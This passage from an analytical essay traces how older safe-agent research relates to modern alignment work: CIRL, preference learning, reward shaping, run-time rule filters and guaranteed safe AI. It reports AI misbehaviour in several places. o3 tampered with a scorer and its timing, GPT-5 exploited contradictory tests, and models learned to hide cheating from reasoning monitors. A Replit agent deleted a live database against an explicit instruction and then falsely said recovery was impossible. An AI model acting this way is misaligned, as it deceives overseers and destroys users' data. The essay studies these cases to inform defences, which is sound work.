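Russell had not forgotten the older work and was still working on the problem. He had co-written the 1999 shaping theorem and the 2000 algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, and in June 2016 he and three colleagues published a new version of inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cited the 1998 and 2000 papers, along with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about giving machines the wrong purpose. It presented its model as a formal definition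 of the value alignment problem.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) describes two flaws in using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to make a robot helpful. The first is that a robot that watches somebody in the morning may infer that coffee is rewarding and start wanting coffee itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward. The second is that the method expects the person to behave as if the robot weren't there, making her coffee as efficiently as possible without showing the robot where she keeps the spare beans.

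Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The human knows the parameter θ that determines this reward, and the robot has to learn it from her actions. In the later off-switch game, the robot is also uncertain about the reward.

In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items of one kind or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to do this infers that θ is below 0.5, estimates it at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The slightly worse demonstration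 gains her about 4 overall.

They also tested this on a simulated robot that navigated a grid after watching a demonstration. An ordinary expert went straight to the most valuable place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A demonstrator who chose her path to teach the robot also visited other valuable places. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, robots with this kind of teacher did better on every measure.

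Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning required a lot of computation at first. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally.

Another follow-up, inverse reward design, deals directly with hand-written rewards. Hadfield-Menell and others proposed it in 2017, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes it. The agent treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what she wanted in the setting she had in mind. If she wrote a reward for crossing grass and gravel and the agent then comes to lava, it can infer that the reward wasn't meant to account for lava and take a cautious route. In experiments, this made reward hacking less likely.

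It is hard to say that this line of work neglected the older research, since Russell and his students knew those results and built on them. They kept the old question of which reward explains a person's behaviour and added the assumption that the person knows the robot is watching.

### Learning from people's choices

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can demonstrate the task, and nobody can demonstrate a backflip for a one-legged robot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead asked people to watch two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. The agent maximises a reward function r̂ learned from these choices, while more comparisons come in. The later training of chatbots by RLHF also used a reward function learned from people's choices.

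To turn choices into numbers, they assumed that

> P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over the two clips. If the first clip's total is 2 and the second's is 1, the person should prefer the first 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random in 10% of cases, which lowers the figure to 71%. Training adjusts r̂ until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and it resembles the Elo system for rating chess players.

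With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500. The one-legged robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the "basic approach has been considered previously". They wrote that theirs was the same as the one Riad Akrour and others had used in 2012 and 2014, and they asked for comparisons much as Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli had in 2012. They also discussed TAMER, a 2009 method by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone that learns a reward from a human trainer. They described their own contribution as making this work with deep neural networks and much more complicated behaviour. Most of the methods they credit are only a few years older than their paper, so the older safe-agent research contributed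 less to it than general statistics and the reinforcement learning of around 2010 did. They mention Ng and Russell's paper mainly to explain why demonstrations aren't always enough.

Shaping reappeared in these experiments, though nobody had planned it. In a racing game, people tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the agent scored better than one trained by a comparable algorithm on the game's real score. Christiano and colleagues recognised this as shaping. The 1999 theorem gives reason for caution, because people's judgments need not take the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A learned reward function that rewards approaching a car without penalising falling back would have the same fault as the bicycle's.

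Their experiments also produced a clear case of reward hacking. When they collected all the comparisons at the start and did not update the reward function afterwards, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Amodei and colleagues had suggested a year earlier that training a reward function in advance might protect it from the agent's influence, but had noted that the function could then learn nothing more, a drawback that proved serious in Pong.

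### Reward hacking in recent models

By 2025, companies were training language models on programming tasks that a computer can score, and researchers were counting how often the models cheated. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 hacked its score in about 30% of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in only 0.7% of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought this might be because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to make a program faster, but it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned that, and interfered with the timing.

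*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, used programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by ignoring the instructions or exploiting the test, so every pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. Developers have since replaced o3 and GPT-5, so these figures don't show how often current models cheat. The figures also come from tasks where cheating was easy or was the only way to pass, and the rate may be quite different in ordinary use.

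The remedies researchers tried on these models draw little on results from before 2005. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests from the model greatly reduced cheating. This is a fairly obvious idea, and Amodei and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2016. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a second model could catch many hacks by reading the first model's written reasoning, but that penalising the first model for suspicious reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating. Anthropic reported in the same year that a model which learned to hack programming tasks also behaved worse elsewhere, and that telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in those tasks largely prevented this spread. Ng and colleagues' theory does not account for this result, because the reward was the same in both cases and only the instructions differed.

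RLHF draws on older work, namely Bradley and Terry's formula and, more loosely, inverse reinforcement learning. But an agent can exploit a learned reward too, as the Pong agent did.

Robotics researchers have applied the 1999 theorem more directly. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared potential-based bonuses with the usual kind on a humanoid robot. The potential-based bonuses sped up learning only slightly, but learning was much less sensitive to their size, which made them easier to tune.

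### Did reinforcement learning researchers already know?

A critic could say, with good evidence, that "Concrete Problems" gave a new name to something every reinforcement learning researcher knew. Ng and colleagues had already called the failures well known in 1999, and Russell and Norvig put the vacuum robot in a standard textbook. Course slides from Brown University (2024) still use the bicycle to show how shaping fails, along with a robot footballer that collects so much reward for touching the ball that scoring hardly matters.

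However, knowing about the problem doesn't seem to have prevented it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), by Knox and other reinforcement learning researchers, applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. The paper appeared 22 years after the theorem and five years after "Concrete Problems", so the new name hadn't prevented the mistakes either.

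The earlier researchers also knew the problem only as separate cases. The theorem covers the circling bicycle but not the evolved radio, which Bird and Layzell reported to specialists in evolutionary computation. Someone who saw circling as a bug in shaping would correct the bonus and look no further. Amodei and colleagues put both kinds of failure in one category with sensor tampering and Goodhart's law. METR relied on a category like this when it counted hacks in more than a thousand attempts at very different tasks, because the hacks shared no mechanism.

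The two vocabularies have since partly merged. *Reward Engineering*, a set of slides for a reinforcement learning course, warns that supplemental rewards can lead to "reward hacking", the later term for the bicycle's problem. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists shaping as a source of misalignment.

I therefore think the restatement was worth making, mostly for its list of causes and its argument that they deserve research, and very little of it duplicated older results. Leaving out the theorem did slight harm, mainly to people who add rewards for progress. Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a reward of 1 for every failing test it repairs and no penalty for breaking one. The agent can keep collecting reward by breaking and repairing the same test, just as the bicycle went round its starting point. If the developer uses the number of passing tests as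 the potential, with the adjustment for γ and for the end of the run, breaking a test loses as much reward as repairing it gains. Stopping an agent from deleting the failing tests would need a different remedy.

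## Whether results from symbolic AI carry over to learned policies

A developer can apply the 1999 theorem on reward bonuses to a coding agent without changing it, but nobody can run Weld and Etzioni's planner inside a neural network. According to the transfer argument, most of the older work is like the planner. Amodei and colleagues took roughly this view in 2016 when they set classical planning and formal verification aside, and some of the older researchers shared it. The argument has four premises about what symbolic methods need:

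1. Somebody has to write the predicates by hand.
2. Somebody has to describe every action's effects correctly.
3. The agent has to have a plan that a person or a program can inspect.
4. The problem has to be small enough for a program to search.

A typical deep-learning agent of 2016 met none of these conditions. Many such agents played Atari games. They received the screen pixels and chose one of at most 18 joystick moves. Suppose a designer wanted such an agent never to shoot a particular character. The agent had no predicate for that character, and nobody had written down what "left and fire" would do on each possible screen. The network contained no readable plan, and no program could search all the screens.

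### What "The Bitter Lesson" says

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made the best-known general case against building human knowledge into AI. He argued that built-in knowledge always helps at first but later holds progress back, and that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually win by a large margin. Most chess researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract, and computer vision researchers have since discarded most of their hand-designed features.

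Sutton's essay doesn't mention safety, constraints or verification. All his examples concern how well a system performs a task that somebody has already defined. The chess program found better moves through search, but programmers had given it the rules of chess. A rule against deleting the only copy of a file is more like those rules than like advice on playing well. No amount of computation will reveal from the disk alone that the owner cares about draft.tex. She has to supply that information, either as a rule or through examples and judgments that a system can learn from. The essay could be a reason to prefer examples and judgments to a rule, but she would still have to provide them.

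The essay is a stronger argument against hand-written descriptions of the world. Sutton wanted researchers to stop building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects or multiple agents, and a planning domain from 1994 consists almost entirely of these. However, he also named search as one of the two methods that scale with computing power, and both planners and model checkers work by searching. His history suggests that learned models will outperform hand-written ones, but not that checking an agent's actions against a rule will stop working.

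### Problems, definitions, algorithms and guarantees

Weld and Etzioni's paper contains four things that later researchers could use: a statement of the problem of incomplete orders, a formal definition of dont-disturb, a planning algorithm, and a guarantee that the finished plan breaks no rule if the action descriptions are correct. Someone who can't use the algorithm may still be able to use the definition.

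| Older work | Problem | Definition | Algorithm | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects (Weld and Etzioni) | Yes | Yes, where software can check the facts | No | No |
| Agents that revise their plans (Gordon) | Yes | Yes | No | Only for software around the network |
| Handing decisions to people (Scerri and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Limits on expected cost (Geibel and Wysotzki) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
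| Bonuses for progress (Ng and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that an item is still usable with a learned policy. All five problems and definitions still apply to neural networks. The theorem about bonuses also still holds in full, because it concerns the reward, regardless of what kind of agent learns from it. But it guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, and a network may never find that policy. Perkins and Barto's guarantee, which belongs with Gordon's case, also holds for neural networks.

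Most of the results that failed to carry over depended on reading or editing the agent's internal plan. The results that did carry over concern the agent's inputs, such as rewards, or its outputs, such as costs and actions. The transfer argument is therefore reliable for most of the older algorithms but not for the definitions.

### Learned models as a source of predicates

A planner from 1994 could use only the predicates that a programmer had given it. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, a 2022 workshop paper by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, considers planners that learn their model of the world from data. A general-purpose learned model could contain many more facts than a model built by hand for one task. It might represent a vase in a robot's way even if the user never mentioned vases. The planner could then detect that its route breaks the vase and search for another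 route.

The paper calls learned models a threat because they also make incomplete orders more likely. Someone who describes a room by hand has to think about what is in it, and may remember the vase. With a ready-made model, the user may not know which facts it contains, or may misunderstand them, such as how small an object has to be to count as "small". Untrained users who give orders in everyday language may also expect the planner to respect social norms without being told to.

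Klassen and colleagues proposed a research programme but ran no experiments. They pointed out that in their earlier test problems, such as the one with the leaking truck, they had added the facts about oil by hand. They also warned that a model which learns its vocabulary from images may learn only the facts people need to state goals, and miss those that describe side effects. They wanted researchers to build safety tests for planners, because the standard planning benchmarks assume that the goal includes everything the user wants.

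A large vocabulary also complicates the simplest remedy, which is to change as few facts as possible. A learned model of a computer might represent every log entry and timestamp. Losing draft.tex would then be one change among thousands, and a planner could choose a plan that destroys the file but writes fewer log entries. With a learned model, designers may not have to write the predicates themselves, but someone still has to decide which ones matter.

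### Rules for agents that use commands

Developers began connecting language models to tools on a large scale in 2023. A language-model agent deletes a file by writing a command such as "rm draft.tex", and pays somebody by calling a function with a recipient and an amount. Its network is no easier to interpret than the Atari player's, but another program can read the command or call before the computer carries it out.

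*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules about such commands. Each rule names an event that triggers it, one or more conditions to check, and a response. In the paper's opening example, if an agent is about to transfer money to someone who isn't a verified family member, the software pauses and asks the user. The software can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or tell the language model to reconsider.

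These responses resemble older ones. Stopping the agent is close to Weld and Etzioni's "refuse", and a preset action could copy a file to tape first, as their planner does when it evades a violation. Friday also asked the user in the Electric Elves. Wang and colleagues apparently arrived at these responses without the older work, since none of the dated items among their 46 references is from before 2011.

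They tested rules on three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Risky scenarios | Result with hand-written rules | Result with rules written by OpenAI's o1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-writing agent | 750 | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run | Caught 87% of risky code |
| Household robot | 250 | Carried out no hazardous task | Stopped between 71% and 96% of risky cases |
| Self-driving system | 8 | Obeyed the law in all 8 | Obeyed the law in 5 |

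The code-writing agent received 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories, and refused many of them. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs themselves, let 58 harmless ones run and blocked the rest. The rules missed 89 programs, but 58 of these came from two categories in which the agent had not written the requested fault. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. Most of the other missed programs had side-channel vulnerabilities, which can leak secrets indirectly, for instance through how long a program takes to run.

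Of the 25 categories, deleting sensitive files is the closest to the 1994 example. The agent refused all 30 instructions in this category by itself, so the rule against deletion was never tested. The experiment is good evidence that run-time rules can work, but it provides no evidence about the case Weld and Etzioni described.

Without rules, the household robot carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a hazard category. With rules it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. A single rule, which allows pouring liquid only onto items listed as safe to get wet, covered 96 of the scenarios. However, Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets. The results are therefore weak evidence about dangers that a designer hasn't anticipated, which were the basis of Amodei and colleagues' objection to listing harms by hand.

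Having a language model write the rules doesn't remove this weakness. The rules from o1 protected the system files named in its examples but not similar ones. One rule banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant. The table gives a range because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper gives 95.56% as both the precision of the robot's rules and the share of risky cases they stopped, but it also reports a recall of 70.96%. Recall normally means the share of risky cases caught, so the lower figure may be the right one.

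Evaluating a rule's conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while a run of the code-writing agent took about 25 seconds. The language model does the planning, so the software only has to check the next command against the rules, whereas Weld and Etzioni's planner had to search for a safe plan.

Judging one command at a time isn't always enough. A filter that does this could let a rover accelerate towards a cliff until it can no longer brake in time. A disk is easier to protect because the agent can always leave it alone. If the rule is that draft.tex must be on the disk or on tape, the filter allows the agent to delete the original once there is a copy on tape, but then blocks it from erasing the tape. The agent will always have a safe option unless something else destroys a copy.

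Later in 2025, the same research group published Pro2Guard, which addresses dangers that build up over several steps. It uses an agent's recorded runs to learn how likely each situation is to lead to an unsafe one, and intervenes when the estimated probability gets too high. This brings back model checking, which Gordon had used on her rovers, this time with a model learned from data.

### Two deletions in 2025

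In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't get the data back.

In Weld and Etzioni's 1994 example, the softbot's owner gave an incomplete order, whereas Lemkin stated the relevant rule and the agent broke it anyway. Weld and Etzioni's planner couldn't have broken a stated rule, but Lemkin's rule was only text in the agent's instructions, which a language model may fail to follow. A separate program that checked every database command against the rule would have stopped the deletion.

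The wording of the rule would have mattered too. A rule that each record must be in the database or in a backup would have allowed the deletion, since a recoverable copy existed. A stricter dont-disturb rule, requiring every record to stay in the live database, would have forbidden it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. This is a firm restriction outside the neural network, so it doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

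Another user reported in the same month that Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, had lost files while moving them to a new folder. Its command to create the folder had failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can instead rename the file to the folder's intended name, so each file overwrote the one before.

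A rule that looks for deletion commands would have missed this, because the agent never issued one. Wang and colleagues suggest such a rule when they describe searching an agent's code for commands such as "rm". Weld and Etzioni's planner checks an action's effects against its rules, whatever the action is called. If the move command were correctly described as overwriting a file when the folder is missing, the planner would make sure that the folder exists.

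But their planner, like the agent, would have wrongly treated the folder as existing, because it assumes that every earlier action worked. Just before the command runs, a modern filter can query the operating system to check whether the folder exists. With this one change, the 1994 rule would have saved the files.

The two cases weaken the premise that somebody has to describe every action correctly. Software companies document what their commands do, and a program can inspect the actual disk instead of relying on the agent's representation of it. The documentation is incomplete and agents can hide commands inside scripts, so the check is safest in the file system itself, where it can stop an overwrite whichever command caused it.

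### Guaranteed safe AI

Some alignment researchers want to use similar checks for much more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a design with three parts. A world model predicts what an AI system's output would do, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier has to approve the output before it can affect anything. In the 1994 planner, the action descriptions, the dont-disturb rules and the check on each effect fill these roles.

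Dalrymple and colleagues, including Stuart Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, trace this division to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961. They also write that automated planners can serve as "self-verifying" AI systems, because a planner can produce plans that both reach a goal and satisfy a safety specification. They point to later planners for worlds where the results of actions are uncertain.

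The proposal allows each part to be more or less rigorous. A specification may consist of human judges' intuitions, formal rules written by hand, or logical rules that use neural networks to recognise concepts. This last kind could express "never delete a file the owner would miss" if a network could recognise such files. A verifier may offer anything from informal tests to a proof that people can read. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm, as Agustín Martinez Suñe pointed out to a critic who thought the proposal required a failure rate of zero.

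The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step. If the verifier proves that a plan is safe for n steps in the model, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

> (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Partly for this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for limited periods, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a trusted backup ready to take over.

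In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used library for testing software, raised three objections. He said that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. He thought that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. He also expected that explicit, verified software would not compete with machine learning where machine learning works best. Separately, he pointed out that a user can use a simple loop to turn an AI built only to answer questions, as some people propose, into an agent.

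Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, accepted that nobody is likely to verify a large language model's parameters. He wants a "gatekeeper" between the model and the world. The model may compute its answer by any method, but it has to submit a proof that the answer meets the specification, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Max Tegmark, another co-author, described a different approach in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. In a toy example, an automated method converted a network that had learned to add numbers into ordinary program code, and a verification tool then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. This would restore the readable plan that the older methods needed, but adding numbers is much simpler than running a company's computers.

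Nora Ammann, also a co-author, answered the objection about world models in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argued that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not its exact value, can still support a guarantee. Designers can use such cautious limits wherever they lack precise knowledge.

Cautious limits work for a temperature because engineers usually know what could raise it, but they are less useful for human behavior. One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would write such limits for human psychology to prove that an AI system won't manipulate its users. If the limits cover everything a person might do after receiving advice, the verifier will have to reject nearly all advice. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the method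 is feasible, but cite open-ended AI systems to argue that it is important.

DNA synthesis illustrates the difference. An earlier paper by Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that synthesis machines should require proof that a sequence is safe. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean predicting a sequence's effects on the human body, which he thought was far beyond present biology. Omohundro replied that a board of experts would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would only need a proof that it can't make anything else. An engineer could plausibly build that machine, but the experts would make the difficult judgment about harm, and the proof would only show that the machine follows their list.

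Hatfield-Dodds is less convincing when he says that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and operators need monitoring to find out when it no longer is. In 2014 Spears similarly told Muehlhauser that autonomous devices need monitors and shut-off mechanisms that are separate from the system's own controls and disconnected from the internet. The proposal seems most promising for narrow channels such as a synthesis machine or a file system, where people can state the rule and a program can check it, but the critics have the stronger case for open-ended conversation.

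### When the older results became usable

The softbot in Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper worked through an operating system's commands, as most coding agents do in 2026 but the typical deep-learning agent of 2016 did not. Trying to apply the paper's dont-disturb constraint to an Atari-playing agent would probably have wasted a researcher's time, so Amodei and colleagues lost little in practice by giving the paper a single sentence.

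That changed once language models could run commands. An operating system can report whether a file exists and has a backup, so the old rule has the predicates it needs. A filter can inspect each command as the agent issues it, without searching for a plan. These advantages don't extend to a robot whose network directly controls its motors, or to a chatbot that gives harmful advice. They may also disappear if an agent is capable enough to find a way around the filter, which was Carey's concern about off-switches. The agents in the *AgentSpec* tests weren't designed to try this.

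Even for coding agents, the benefit developers would have gained from the older papers is easy to exaggerate. Database engineers already kept development and live systems separate, so Replit didn't need a paper on planning to learn the practice. The 1994 paper would have been more useful to people designing rule languages, because its rules refer to effects instead of command names and forbid only new damage, and it treats cleanup separately. AgentSpec already has what a cleanup rule needs, since its rules can trigger when the agent finishes and carry out a preset action.

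Knowing the older work might have led to such rule languages sooner, but probably by two years at most, because developers first connected language models to tools on a large scale in 2023 and *AgentSpec* appeared in March 2025.

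## Whether earlier engagement would have changed priorities or credibility

Weld and Etzioni's rule was of little use for the Atari-playing agents of 2016. But alignment researchers who knew the older work better might still have chosen different problems, or persuaded more people in mainstream AI to take them seriously. These possibilities need separate evidence, because a researcher can cite an old paper without changing what she works on, and even if her work does change, others may not take it more seriously.

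### What people worked on from 2013 to 2017

MIRI spent most of this period studying idealised agents. Its mathematicians worked on tiling agents and on how a reasoner should assign probabilities to statements it hasn't had time to prove, such as a claim about a distant digit of pi. In September 2016 MIRI (2016) announced its largest grant up to then, $500,000 from the Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder. The grant supported this research and a newer agenda on machine learning.

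The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, made the first large effort to involve mainstream AI researchers. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk then gave it $10 million for research, as GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* recounts. FLI also published an open letter, which many AI researchers signed, and a longer document on what to study.

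In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the published version of that document, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) divided technical work on robust AI into four parts. Verification is about whether a system meets its formal requirements, and validity is about whether a system that meets them might still do something unwanted. Security deals with attackers, and control with people's ability to correct a running system. Gordon had worked on verification, Weld and Etzioni on validity, and Scerri and colleagues on control. Early in their discussion, Russell and colleagues quoted Weld and Etzioni's warning that society would reject unsafe agents.

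This document uses the 1994 paper to justify the research it recommends, so the charge of neglect is weaker against it than against most of the later papers on side effects.

FLI then asked for proposals and received almost 300. In July 2015, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million over three years. Daniel Weld, first author on the call to arms 21 years earlier, was among the winners and received alignment money to continue the same work. *AI Researcher Daniel Weld* (Revathi Kumar, 2016) gives the amount as $200,000, about 3% of the total, for a project called "Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning". Weld's summary says that planners don't understand harm and can't tell good side effects from bad ones. He proposed to give agents social norms that people could trust them not to knowingly violate.

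A year later, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave machine learning researchers a different starting point. Amodei and colleagues named five problems and suggested experiments that a student could try with the tools of the time. The names spread quickly, and researchers working on impact penalties, Safety Gym and cheating by language models all took up problems from the list. The paper's timing and its authors' positions at Google Brain and OpenAI probably contributed a lot to its influence, as did its content.

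### What a reader of the older work would have chosen

Weld's grant is the closest thing to a test of whether knowing the older literature would have changed priorities. He knew the 1994 paper as well as anybody, had money to extend it, and already thought side effects mattered. But in an October 2016 interview for FLI, he talked mostly about explaining what learned models do. He called understanding and trusting machines "the key problem to solve" in AI safety, because machine learning was behind nearly every success in AI.

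His example was an image classifier trained on pictures in which every dog is brown or black. It may classify a white dog as not a dog, with such high confidence that it has no reason to ask for help. Weld wanted to find such blind spots and have the system explain its mistakes. Kumar's profile listed only one publication for the project, an opinion article in the news outlet GeekWire.

Weld hadn't entirely dropped the older concern. He still wanted an agent to ask a person before it carried out an unusual plan. It could go ahead with actions 1 to 3 if it had often seen people take them, but it should check first if it had found a clever plan that used action 5, which people rarely took. Friday faced a version of this problem in the Electric Elves, though here the reason for asking is that the plan is unusual. But Weld's main interest had moved to learned models, most likely because the rest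 of AI had moved there too. One researcher's interview is weak evidence, and Weld may have continued the planning work without discussing it. Still, the interview suggests that knowing the earlier literature did little to keep researchers from moving to deep learning.

MIRI's choices are better documented because its executive director, Nate Soares, explained them. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project published anonymous reviews of three MIRI papers, and Soares replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He expected MIRI to make more difference by working on questions that fit badly into established parts of computer science. He hoped that some deep problems might be easy but ill-suited to the usual methods, and that a non-profit could take them on because academics had little reason to.

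Someone with this strategy won't change course after finding a good paper in an established field. If anything, Gordon's proofs and the follow-up work at NASA would have confirmed that others were already handling verification. Soares agreed with his critics that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be built on logic. MIRI used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for making precise statements about what a program will do. Soares wanted the program verification community to develop tools for adaptive systems, and hoped that MIRI's work on reflection would push it in that direction.

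"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (2015), one of the reviewed papers, came surprisingly close to the older literature. It is about getting a theorem prover to reason about its own proofs. Its model problem is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may rewrite its own code, which is nearly the draft.tex problem with self-modification added. One reviewer liked the example but wanted a survey of other possible solutions, and wasn't aware of any.

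Gordon's fixed checker suggests that designers could keep the checker and the part that protects the file out of the system's reach, and let the system rewrite everything else. Another reviewer made a similar proposal, to let an agent improve some of its components as long as they keep certain weak properties. Soares answered that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help. A reader of Gordon would have added a useful comparison to the paper, and could have pointed out that a fixed checker is an easier option for an engineer who only wants to protect the file. But MIRI's question about trusting a successor would probably have stayed the same.

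The effect on the machine learning agenda is harder to judge. Russell and colleagues called the handover between automated driving and a human driver a promising area for research. Anyone who knew the Electric Elves could have started from a tested model of such handovers instead of an open question. If someone at OpenAI had read Altman in 2016, they might have built Safety Gym a year or two earlier. In both cases, knowing the earlier work would have changed the researchers' starting point more than their choice of problems.

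A shortage of suitable people also limited the choices. An outside reviewer of the paper on theorem provers guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. Planning and verification had many more researchers, but most already had jobs, students and funders, and had no particular reason to read a MIRI report. Citing their work would have been easy, but FLI's grants gave them something they could use. Weld, for example, returned to the subject of side effects when he was offered funding.

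MIRI's priorities would therefore probably have stayed much the same. The conclusion is weaker for the wider field, because the best evidence would be the roughly 260 proposals that FLI turned down. If many came from planning or verification researchers who wanted to continue the older work, the field's leaders passed over people willing to do it. If few did, there was little interest in continuing that work.

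### A sceptical panel that included the older authors

The argument about credibility holds only if mainstream researchers distrusted alignment work partly because it ignored theirs. AAAI's presidential panel of 2008–09 gives some idea of what these researchers objected to before most alignment papers existed. Eric Horvitz, then AAAI's president, commissioned the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell.

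AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including several who had done the older research on safe agents. Etzioni had co-written "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)", Spears had verified adaptive agents, and Tambe had built the Electric Elves. Horvitz had published the rule for when an agent should act and when it should ask, and Andrew Ng was the first author of the 1999 theorem on reward bonuses. Another member, Sheila McIlraith, later co-wrote the 2022 papers on side effects in planning.

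If ignorance of this literature was the main obstacle to taking alignment seriously, researchers who knew it should have been the easiest to convince. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel had reviewed earlier efforts to guide autonomous systems, including research resembling a formal version of Asimov's laws. The panel was still sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Its subgroup on these questions wanted AI researchers to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

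The panel saw value in some of the research that alignment researchers later wanted, and it accepted many of the underlying technical problems, although it rejected the forecast that made them urgent. Its members agreed that people needed better ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do. They also discussed smoother transitions between automated reasoning and human control, and machines that can explain their goals and uncertainties.

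Horvitz and Selman's report summarises the group's views and doesn't record what each member thought. Spears, at least, was more worried by 2014, when she told Muehlhauser that autonomy was already outpacing safety and security in much of the commercial sector. She wanted government regulation before any disaster, and suggested that one of the American president's science advisers take charge of the issue. But her examples were household devices such as internet-connected ovens and thermostats, and her argument didn't depend on superintelligence.

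In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk from about 2014, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency, and that warnings from outside AI had seemed alarmist. Five years later, he said, many AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. A literature review could not have produced that change in opinion, since it depended on what machines could do.

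### Would a citation have won over Etzioni?

Oren Etzioni is a particularly good case because he helped write the paper that alignment researchers are supposed to have neglected. By the mid-2010s he ran the Allen Institute for AI and was one of the best-known critics of warnings about superintelligence. In December 2014 he published an essay arguing that AI would empower people, not exterminate them. Its main objection was that popular fears equate intelligence with autonomy, and Ramez Naam quoted this in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015).

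This objection is consistent with the 1994 paper, in which a highly autonomous but not very intelligent softbot does damage. Someone who starts from this example can spend a career worrying about careless agents without ever worrying about superintelligent ones.

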